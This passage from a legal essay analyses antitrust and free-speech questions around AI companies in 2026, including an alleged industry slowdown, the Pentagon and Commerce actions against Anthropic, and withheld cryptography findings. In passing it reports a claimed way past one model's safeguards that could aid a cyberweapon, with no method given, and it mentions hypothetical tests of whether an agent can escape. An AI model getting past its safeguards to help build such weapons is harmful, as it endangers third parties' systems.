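The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. The request does not prove much, because a careful company asks whether a plan is lawful before carrying it out. Treating the question as an admission would also discourage companies from asking. Altman's refusal to wait is more awkward for the companies, though he may have thought the work he had in mind was legal.

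### What subscribers would have lost

If the companies did agree, the plaintiffs have a credible theory of harm. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, without much inquiry into their effects, and an agreement to improve products more slowly restricts quality in a similar way.

Governments have brought cases of this kind before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

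In those cases delay harmed the public, whereas the AI companies say delay would protect it. They would argue that this difference makes their plan a new kind of arrangement, which a judge should examine under the rule of reason before condemning it. They would also point to developers outside the alleged agreement, including makers of open-weight models, who could catch up while the four held back.

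Subscribers are better placed than X was in its suit against advertisers, because they buy directly from the companies they accuse. But they have to show a loss, and the price of a subscription has not gone up. Levine explains that they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that they pay the same price for a product that has improved less than it would have under competition.

Suppose a subscriber pays Arden $20 a month. Competition would have led Arden to release a new model on 1 March, worth $5 a month more to her than the old one, but Arden agreed with Bexley and Croft to wait until 1 June. She loses $15 over the three months, which the Sherman Act's damages rule triples to $45. With ten million subscribers like her, Arden would owe $450 million.

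Every figure in that calculation except the price would be hard to prove. Nobody can observe when the model would otherwise have come out, and many subscribers use a chatbot for simple tasks, such as finding recipes, and would not notice a new model. The extra three months might also make the model better, if Arden used them to stop it from breaking into other people's computers.

The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement's effect has not yet appeared in any product, but they argue that it has already changed the companies' investments and planned release dates. The concession is a serious problem for their damages claim but less so for their request for an injunction, because the Clayton Act, a companion to the Sherman Act, allows injunctions against threatened harm.

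A California federal judge recently dismissed another antitrust claim by ChatGPT users, who said Microsoft had undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). That dispute was about a supplier's power over one AI company, so it is a poor guide to a case about an alleged agreement among four competitors.

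### The engineers' safety defence

The companies' natural defence is that a slower race is safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where the society argued that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The society's code of ethics forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. A client who disliked the fee could start again with another engineer, but could not compare prices before choosing.

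Justice John Paul Stevens called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones, so a court could not hear evidence that it does the opposite in some industry. He refused to make an exception for "potentially dangerous goods and services". All eight justices who took part agreed that the society had broken the law.

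The engineers' argument resembles the one in the July letter, whose signatories also blamed competition for discouraging caution. Black had written in *Associated Press* that good motives do not excuse an anticompetitive agreement, so the companies' sincerity would not be a defense either. The Court applied the same principle in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). The NCAA asked for lenient treatment because its rules on athletes' pay served educational values, and the justices unanimously told it to take that argument to Congress.

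One defense of a slowdown is that many safety agreements help competition. If Arden, Bexley and Croft adopt the same test for whether an agent can escape, customers can compare the results, and a hospital worried about safety may buy its first model. Stevens himself accepted that a profession's ethical rules may promote competition. This argument is sound, but it justifies the test, not a promise to release nothing until June, because each company could run the test and compete to pass it first.

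Another reply is that customers' choices cannot protect third parties. Someone choosing between chatbots has little reason to pay extra for a model that will not attack another company's servers, so competition for customers will undersupply that kind of safety. The economics is right, but the same problem existed in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The Court rejected the engineers' safety defense of their ban on competitive bidding, even though it knew that a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

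A better reply on policy is that some mistakes are irreversible. Stevens's faith in competition makes sense where buyers can learn from failure and stop hiring engineers whose buildings collapse. If a single failure could be catastrophic and permanent, buyers may have no later chance to reward careful sellers. A judge who accepted this argument would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and decide how much delay it justified, which is close to what Stevens said judges must leave to Congress.

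### Slowing oneself and stopping others

Black's distinction fits this case imperfectly. AP's members combined to keep news from competing papers. Four companies that agree to hold back their own models do not stop anyone else from building or publishing one, just as two newspapers that agree not to print the names of crime victims do not stop other papers from printing them. The alleged agreement may still be illegal as an ordinary restraint on output.

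Under Justice Black's distinction, the First Amendment protects the essay and the replies to it as speech, but it would not protect a promise that the executives made through them. The plaintiffs may use the posts as evidence of such a promise.

The newsrooms' objection applies here too, because executives who fear a long lawsuit may stop debating safety in public, where others can check what they say. A judge can reduce this risk by requiring some evidence of a commitment other than the executives' stated opinions.

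A remedy would probably resemble the 1945 decree, since a court could forbid the companies to coordinate their pace while leaving each free to slow down on its own. It might also restrict what the companies say. In the engineers' case, the Court upheld an order that barred the society from officially calling competitive bidding unethical, though Chief Justice Burger dissented from that part of the ruling on First Amendment grounds.

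The comparison with AP would become much closer if the companies tried to bind outsiders. They would have a motive, because a slowdown among four companies would mostly benefit a fifth that didn't join. Suppose Dunmore, a new developer, refuses to join Arden, Bexley and Croft in waiting until June. The three persuade the large cloud companies to rent computing power only to developers approved by a joint standards body, which rejects Dunmore for moving too fast. Dunmore can then no longer train its model because of an arrangement its competitors made.

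The Supreme Court considered something similar in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A gas industry association refused its seal of approval to a heater, and utilities that belonged to the association would not supply gas for it. The heater's maker said the tests were arbitrary and influenced by its competitors. The Court held that the maker had a valid claim under section 1. The allegations against the four AI companies don't go this far, though a standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would need rules to prevent this kind of exclusion.

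### Asking the government together

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that would restrain competition. The rule comes from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). A group of railways had run a publicity campaign against long-distance lorries, partly through articles that seemed to come from independent citizens. They helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier lorries. Justice Black held for a unanimous Court that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even though the railways wanted to damage a competitor, because people must be free to tell their government what they want.

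*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying of executive officials, and lawyers call the combined rule Noerr-Pennington. The rule covers the July letter's appeal to the government and Amodei's request for a waiver. It would also cover a joint campaign by all four companies for a law that slowed every developer in the country, including those that did not want it.

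Noerr-Pennington would not protect an agreement among the AI companies to hold back their models until Congress acted. The lawyers in Washington, D.C., who stopped taking cases until the city raised their fees were also seeking a change in the law, and the Court held that they could lobby for it but could not boycott to get it. The doctrine also does not protect a sham, such as a series of baseless lawsuits meant only to wear down a competitor.

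Under *Pennington*, a judge may admit protected lobbying as evidence of the purpose behind other conduct, if it is relevant and not unduly prejudicial. The plaintiffs could therefore quote the July letter to explain why the companies might want an agreement, though they could not recover damages for the letter.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

Amodei's narrow waiver would be less useful than it sounds if it came only from an enforcement agency. Companies can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented *Buist*. Requesting one could still help, because the companies would have to write down what they meant to discuss, and a judge could later compare that with what they did.

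Congress has gone further for joint research. Under a 1984 statute, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government in advance face only actual damages instead of triple damages. The statute suits a shared laboratory for testing dangerous models but not a slowdown, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research.

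The Defense Production Act offers a fuller defence. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Officials attend the meetings, and the attorney general checks that no less restrictive plan would work. The government used the act in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An agreement on the pace of AI might qualify, but the president would have to be willing to sponsor it. Fortune reports that Donald Trump has rejected the companies' calls for regulation and called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy".

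The Senate bill's clause on agreements to limit the release or use of AI seems to cover an agreement to delay releasing a finished model, but it may not cover an agreement to train the next one more slowly.

A state could also act. *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a case about California's scheme for limiting raisin sales, held that the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints that a state itself imposes. Private companies can rely on this only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises it, so California could not protect the four companies merely by approving what they had already decided.

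In November 2026, two months after the subscribers sued, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers on whether AI companies need an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance makes sense for shared tests and warnings, which are probably lawful already, so companies mainly need a regulator to confirm it. It is less helpful for a joint slowdown, because it cannot make an illegal agreement legal. Companies that want to agree to wait will need a statute, or a government that sets the pace for all of them.

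## Government orders that closed access to Anthropic's models

In 2026 the federal government twice cut off access to Anthropic's models, first for its own agencies and military contractors and later, in effect, for every user in the world. People who lose access this way usually fail if they sue the company for violating their freedom of speech, even when officials have openly urged the company to act.

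### Suing the company

Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group that is also suing members of the Trusted News Initiative, brought such a suit against Meta. Starting in 2019, Meta put a banner on the group's Facebook page that sent readers to the government's Centers for Disease Control (CDC). It labelled some of the group's posts false and removed the button through which the group had raised more than $40,000 that year. The group also accused Meta of hiding its posts from most users.

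Representative Adam Schiff wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in February 2019 to ask what Facebook was doing about vaccine misinformation. The donation button disappeared in May. Senator Amy Klobuchar later urged the company to act against prominent anti-vaccine campaigners. Meta also had a portal where officials could ask it to remove particular posts.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Meta, with one judge dissenting in part. Judge Eric Miller (2024), in *Children’s Health Defense v. Meta Platforms*, explained that a plaintiff has to meet two requirements before a court will treat a private company as the state. The harm must come from a rule the government imposed or a right it created, not from the company's own policy. The company must also pass at least one of four tests:

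- Public function: it does something that has traditionally been government's job.
- Joint action: it willingly takes part in a joint activity with government.
- Compulsion: government forces the decision, or encourages it so strongly that the law treats the decision as government's own.
- Nexus: government has a close enough connection with the particular decision.

The group failed the first requirement because Meta had applied its own policy on misinformation. Miller considered joint action and compulsion anyway. Joint action requires the company and the government to agree on something specific. The CDC had said that it "engaged" social media companies to contain misinformation, but containing it could mean deleting a post, showing it to fewer people or answering it, and nobody had settled what counted as misinformation. Meta was free to conclude that "the CDC sometimes has a point".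 On compulsion, neither Schiff nor Klobuchar had threatened a penalty, and a single legislator cannot impose one. Meta could also tighten its rules to prevent regulation without becoming a state actor.

Miller also doubted, without deciding, that a company acting under coercion is the right defendant, because the officials have wronged it too. On that reasoning, a user with stronger evidence that officials forced the company to act has less reason to sue the company.

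Judge Daniel Collins thought Meta's dealings with the government, taken together, were enough for the group to seek an injunction. The group then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. One of the questions in Meta's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) is whether platforms' immunity under section 230 turns their removal decisions into state action. The Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

### When pressure becomes censorship

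A user has a better chance against the officials. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unfit for young people, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that its methods were unconstitutional censorship. The Court also let the publishers sue, although the commission had written to the distributor, not to them.

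The National Rifle Association (NRA) made a similar complaint in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). It alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if the insurer stopped doing business with the NRA. A unanimous Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed. Officials may criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to stop dealing with the speaker, but they may not threaten to use their power in order to suppress the speaker's views. To tell persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned consequences.

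Suppose Arden closed the account of Maria Lund, the baker campaigning for rent control, after a call from a city official. If the official only complained that her campaign was misleading people, Arden made a free choice. If he asked Arden to close the account, Arden could refuse. But if he was also deciding whether to give Arden a city contract, and said he would remember its answer, he made a threat. Lund could then sue him, though she would probably have no claim against Arden.

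Lund would first have to find out about the call and show that it made a difference. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that they had no standing, meaning no right to bring the case. The plaintiffs had not shown that particular officials caused particular restrictions and would probably do so again. The platforms had begun restricting such posts before much of the pressure started, and had their own reasons to continue. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. Lund would have the same difficulty if an Arden executive had decided to close her account before the call.

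### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military customers but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Both restrictions were only written terms, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses the model.

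According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

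Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". This would have barred even uses unrelated to military work, such as an army base's caterer using Claude for its invoices.

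The formal designations followed in March. Hegseth relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the presidential ban, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations on 26 March. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

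The government argued that it would have reacted the same way if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe it. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the government gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and nobody had recorded a concern about the supply chain until the dispute became public. In the official memo justifying the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing it, he emailed Amodei about the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

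The government also changed its security argument during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the military has installed it. The government then said its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version, but Lin found no evidence that the company had tried or planned to.

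The government's point about silence has some force, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon and criticised it in the same week, which makes the two hard to separate. The breadth of the response is stronger evidence for Lin's view. Cancelling the contract would have settled a disagreement over its terms, but the government ordered the housing finance agency to stop using Claude, an order that had nothing to do with weapons.

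Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She called this a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with a target. It could have hurt Anthropic as much as a group boycott, even without any agreement among the contractors. *Vullo* concerned a similar tactic, involving insurers rather than contractors. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government, but the Pentagon may still choose another supplier.

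The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion under a 2018 procurement law that Claude posed a risk to its systems.

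Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes and different restrictions. The Washington court allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Lin rejected the much wider bans. But the judges disagreed about the facts. The Washington majority found good reasons in much the same material that Lin considered a pretext.

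Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review. Axios had reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) that the government would probably appeal Lin's decision. As of early December, there was no sign of a later ruling in either case. The caterer may therefore use Claude for its invoices, but not for its Pentagon work.

### The directive of 12 June

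The second episode lasted 18 days and affected far more people. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use them inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that it had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

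Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' explanations. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said the administration acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software flaws. It said the government had known about those flaws before Fable's release, and that other public models could find them too.

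If Sacks was right about the danger, the government had a good reason to act quickly. Its reason for basing the rule on nationality is less clear, since an American criminal can use a cyberweapon as easily as a foreign criminal can. Lutnick did not mention cybersecurity in his letter. Gizmodo reports that he cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models.

Critics also suspected the government of acting on a grudge. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. Anthropic could have used these facts as evidence of retaliation, but they don't prove it, because Commerce may have had a genuine warning from the tester.

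Amodei was in an awkward position because days earlier he had argued that government should have the power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a secret letter sent on a Friday evening provided no protection against either.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which allow Commerce to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce had never before used one to control who may type questions into an AI model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

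Export law can apply inside the United States. If an American company gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in Ohio, the law may treat this as an export to Canada, called a "deemed export". This rule applies only if the company releases the technology to the engineer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot company doesn't release technology to its users, because they receive answers and never see the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

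Commerce could answer that access amounts to release because foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay responds by pointing out that the rule on deemed exports excludes the object code of ordinary software, the form that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein also considers whether an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. This could justify controlling some answers, but it is a poor reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from using a model to summarise a lease. Commerce could justify the blanket ban only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards did not work. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally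 covered it.

Export law fits the model weights better, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. An export control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

The order also raised doubts about procedure. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence that concerns users from a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but he restricted every foreign national. Members of Congress asked in a letter whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as one of the statutes requires for new controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Rozenshtein found the government's general theory plausible on its face, but its application to ordinary users looks weak.

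### How access returned

Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Four days later, Lutnick wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "no longer required" a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July.

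Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted it was still unclear what Anthropic had changed to satisfy him. No federal statute requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model, so a competitor could not tell from this episode how to avoid the same treatment.

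One customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, makes software for drafting and managing legal cases. It was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued the government, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion did not sue Anthropic, which it said "took no independent action" against it, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left little for a judge to decide.

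### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and was starting with a limited preview "at their request". It did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI agreed to the limited preview because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

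Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies took part with the government's approval. OpenAI said only that it had told the government who they were. The difference matters because a government that approves each customer decides who may use the model.

Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. The agencies had not yet worked out the details, but government experts tested GPT-5.6 in the meantime. The administration dropped its objections in early July, and OpenAI set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

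OpenAI called its limits voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. A company that needs the government's goodwill has a reason to say so, and two weeks earlier the government had shown what it could do to a company that refused. Under *Vullo*, a court could take that into account. But there is no public evidence that an official mentioned consequences to OpenAI, and the company felt able to criticise the arrangement publicly. On this evidence, the government made a request, although Anthropic's experience must have made it harder to refuse.

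### Who could sue whom

The user's position depends mostly on how far the decision was the company's own.

| Episode | Order, threat, request or free choice | Possible First Amendment or statutory claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts off Windsurf, 2025 | Free choice | None against Anthropic under the First Amendment |
| Meta restricts Children's Health Defense, from 2019 | Meta's free choice, after requests from officials | None against Meta; a claim against officials would have to overcome *Murthy* |
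| Hegseth's ultimatum, February 2026 | Threat | Anthropic against the government |
| Bans and designations, February and March 2026 | Order | Anthropic against the government; a contractor that had to drop Claude could also sue the government |
| Export-control directive, June 2026 | Order | Anthropic or a customer against the government |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Request | None against OpenAI; a customer would need evidence of a threat to sue the government |

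A customer in Legion's position could also invoke the reader's right that Corliss Lamont used against the Post Office in 1965, because here the government blocked a sale that both buyer and seller wanted. The customer would have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as speech, and the government would reply that it was trying to prevent cyberattacks, not suppress ideas. The argument that Commerce exceeded its statutory powers avoids both problems, so it is probably better.

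Black's distinction does not apply here, and suing Anthropic under the Sherman Act would make no sense, because the company had combined with nobody and wanted to keep selling. The government sued AP in 1942 to open a private arrangement, but in June 2026 it closed one that suited both sides. A court could have restored access by cancelling the order, without forcing any company to carry speech or serve a customer.

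### The JAWBONE Act

Informal pressure is harder to trace to the government than a formal order. In June 2026, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the JAWBONE Act to address such pressure. The bill would let people sue federal agencies and employees for "coercion or attempted coercion" of companies that carry speech. These companies include AI providers, social media platforms and broadcasters, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports the bill.

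The sponsors have different complaints. Cruz accuses the Biden administration of using a cybersecurity agency against speech on social media (Roll Call, 2026), while Wyden points to Trump's threats against cable companies over late-night shows (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights*). Each party has reason to fear what the other might do in office, which may help the bill.

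A plaintiff could recover money, though not punitive damages, even if the company had resisted the pressure. Currently, people silenced by federal officials can ask a court to stop them but can very rarely obtain damages. Under the bill, not every government message to a platform counts as coercive, according to Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026). An official could still tell OpenAI that a model seemed dangerous and ask it to wait.

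The disclosure rules might help users more than the right to sue. The government would have to report its communications about platforms' content decisions through a portal, and agencies would have to send some of their messages to Congress. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost because they could not connect particular officials with particular restrictions, and these records could show the connection. But Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff has suffered an injury. If Arden ignored the official and kept Lund's account open, Lund might have nothing to sue over. Arden would have a better case because it had received the threat, but it might not want to annoy the official again.

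## OpenAI and Anthropic withholding cryptography findings

When a company has its own reasons for doing what officials quietly ask, outsiders struggle to tell whose decision it was. This problem arose in December 2026 over weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in some of the mathematics used to encrypt passwords, payments and messages. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's codes and breaks those of other countries, and kept the details from the public.

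### A week of announcements

On 30 November Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending*. The government was worried about other discoveries, which AI companies had disclosed to it privately.

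On 2 December the NSA told operators of national security systems to move faster to the new "post-quantum" standards. It said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. In a second notice that day, issued with two other government bodies, the NSA said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the faster move.

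The New York Times reported the next day that, some weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) noted in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report.

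In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to their models, but did not mention a pause.

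Later reports suggest that the administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it did, but that it is unclear whether all of them paused. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic paused in October, and Google and OpenAI in November. Wheatley also writes that the order came only in the week of the public warning, which cannot be right if the pause dates are correct. The Times's account of an earlier request fits those dates better.

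Nobody in government or at the companies has said which encryption is affected or how badly. Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, collects the clues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. One respected programmer inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a widely used method. The government or the labs had briefed Cloudflare, whose chief executive advised people to assume that both of the main methods on the web were affected. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 per cent of its value.

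### Goldwasser's argument

Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at MIT, won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for helping to found modern cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution about publishing discoveries that threaten systems in use, because defenders need time to assess them and respond. But she objects to slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so stopping those attempts would leave everyone less sure which methods are safe. She adds that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few AI companies.

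The joint statement supports her last point, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months, though they did not say the weaknesses were the same. If two companies could do it, a third probably can, and it may not report what it finds to anyone.

The best objection is that the companies' work could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could do this and use the work to make progress of its own. Unpublished research is still stored on servers, and a pause would leave less to steal. The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the likely thieves are. According to Wheatley, some experts put China's best models about 90 days behind the American ones. If they are right, a pause of several months would give up the whole lead to protect part of it.

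Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in it, which she discloses. A more serious problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic cite her against slowing research while withholding their results from most of the people who would normally check them. She would accept a delay to help defenders, but her case for open scrutiny gets weaker the longer the delay lasts, and the companies gave no end date.

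### Keeping findings back

The First Amendment protects a company's decision not to publish its own research, just as it protects a newspaper's decision to drop a story. Cryptographers therefore have no right to see Anthropic's methods.

If OpenAI and Anthropic instead promised each other to stay silent, they would be limiting themselves, like the two newspapers that agree not to name crime victims, and anyone else who found the same weakness could still publish it. The agreement could restrain trade if customers were buying the findings, but neither company sells them. It would also prevent a form of competition, in which each company advertises its model by announcing what the model has broken, but few bank customers would mind losing that.

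Nothing public shows that they made such a promise. They wrote a statement together, so they discussed at least its wording, but a joint statement can describe two separate decisions. Each company also had a reason to keep quiet whatever the other did, because publishing an attack on encryption that banks use could do enormous damage, and the publisher would get the blame.

A promise would still have had some value to the companies. Scientists get credit for publishing first, and a company that waits alone may see its competitor announce the discovery. The NSA might have solved this problem by assuring each company that the other would wait. If each agreed on that condition, a court could find an agreement between them even if they had never spoken, as happened with the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. There would be no such agreement if each simply accepted the agency's advice.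 Only the correspondence, which is secret, could show which of these happened.

Caputo and colleagues quote Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that the leading AI companies had promised in a "historic White House Accord" to act responsibly. The accord is another possible source of a joint commitment, but a general pledge is very weak evidence of one. A term about cryptographic discoveries would be much stronger evidence.

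The outside experts who know about the findings are less free to discuss them than the companies are. As Soghoian understands it, they are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Confidentiality is a common condition of early access, and a company could require it without combining with competitors. But these experts are best able to tell the public whether the companies' reassurances are justified. They might have a First Amendment claim if the government imposed the secrecy, but if the companies imposed it, they could rely only on the terms they accepted.

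### Making models refuse customers

The new safeguards affect people who have no findings to withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would prevent their commercial and internal models from "helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography". This restricts what customers can investigate, and perhaps what they can later publish.

Suppose Ruth Adler, who teaches cryptography, wants to test the encryption in a bank card and warn the bank if she finds a flaw. She asks Arden's model to look for a mathematical shortcut, and it refuses. She then tries Bexley, which checks who she is and lets her continue. If the two companies had promised each other to refuse every such request, Bexley could not have let her continue, and she would have had to use a smaller company's model or an open-weight one.

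When Arden refuses alone, it makes much the same choice as when it declines to write about rent control, and it has better reason for caution. A joint refusal is closer to the AP by-laws because it withholds material that researchers need for their own work, so Black's distinction would apply.

Adler would still have to prove harm to competition, which is difficult for someone who wants to publish a paper. A business that sells security tests would have a better case, because it could show that its tests had become slower or more expensive and that its customers had no better alternative. Its case would be stronger still if Arden also sold security tests and exempted its own staff.

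The companies have said that "both companies" are increasing safeguards, but not whether they agreed to do so. They also haven't said publicly whether they use a common definition of a forbidden attack, whether either may make exceptions for researchers, or whether Google is doing the same. It would matter a great deal to Adler if they had promised that neither would relax its filters without the other's consent, but not if each designed its own filters and they only announced them together.

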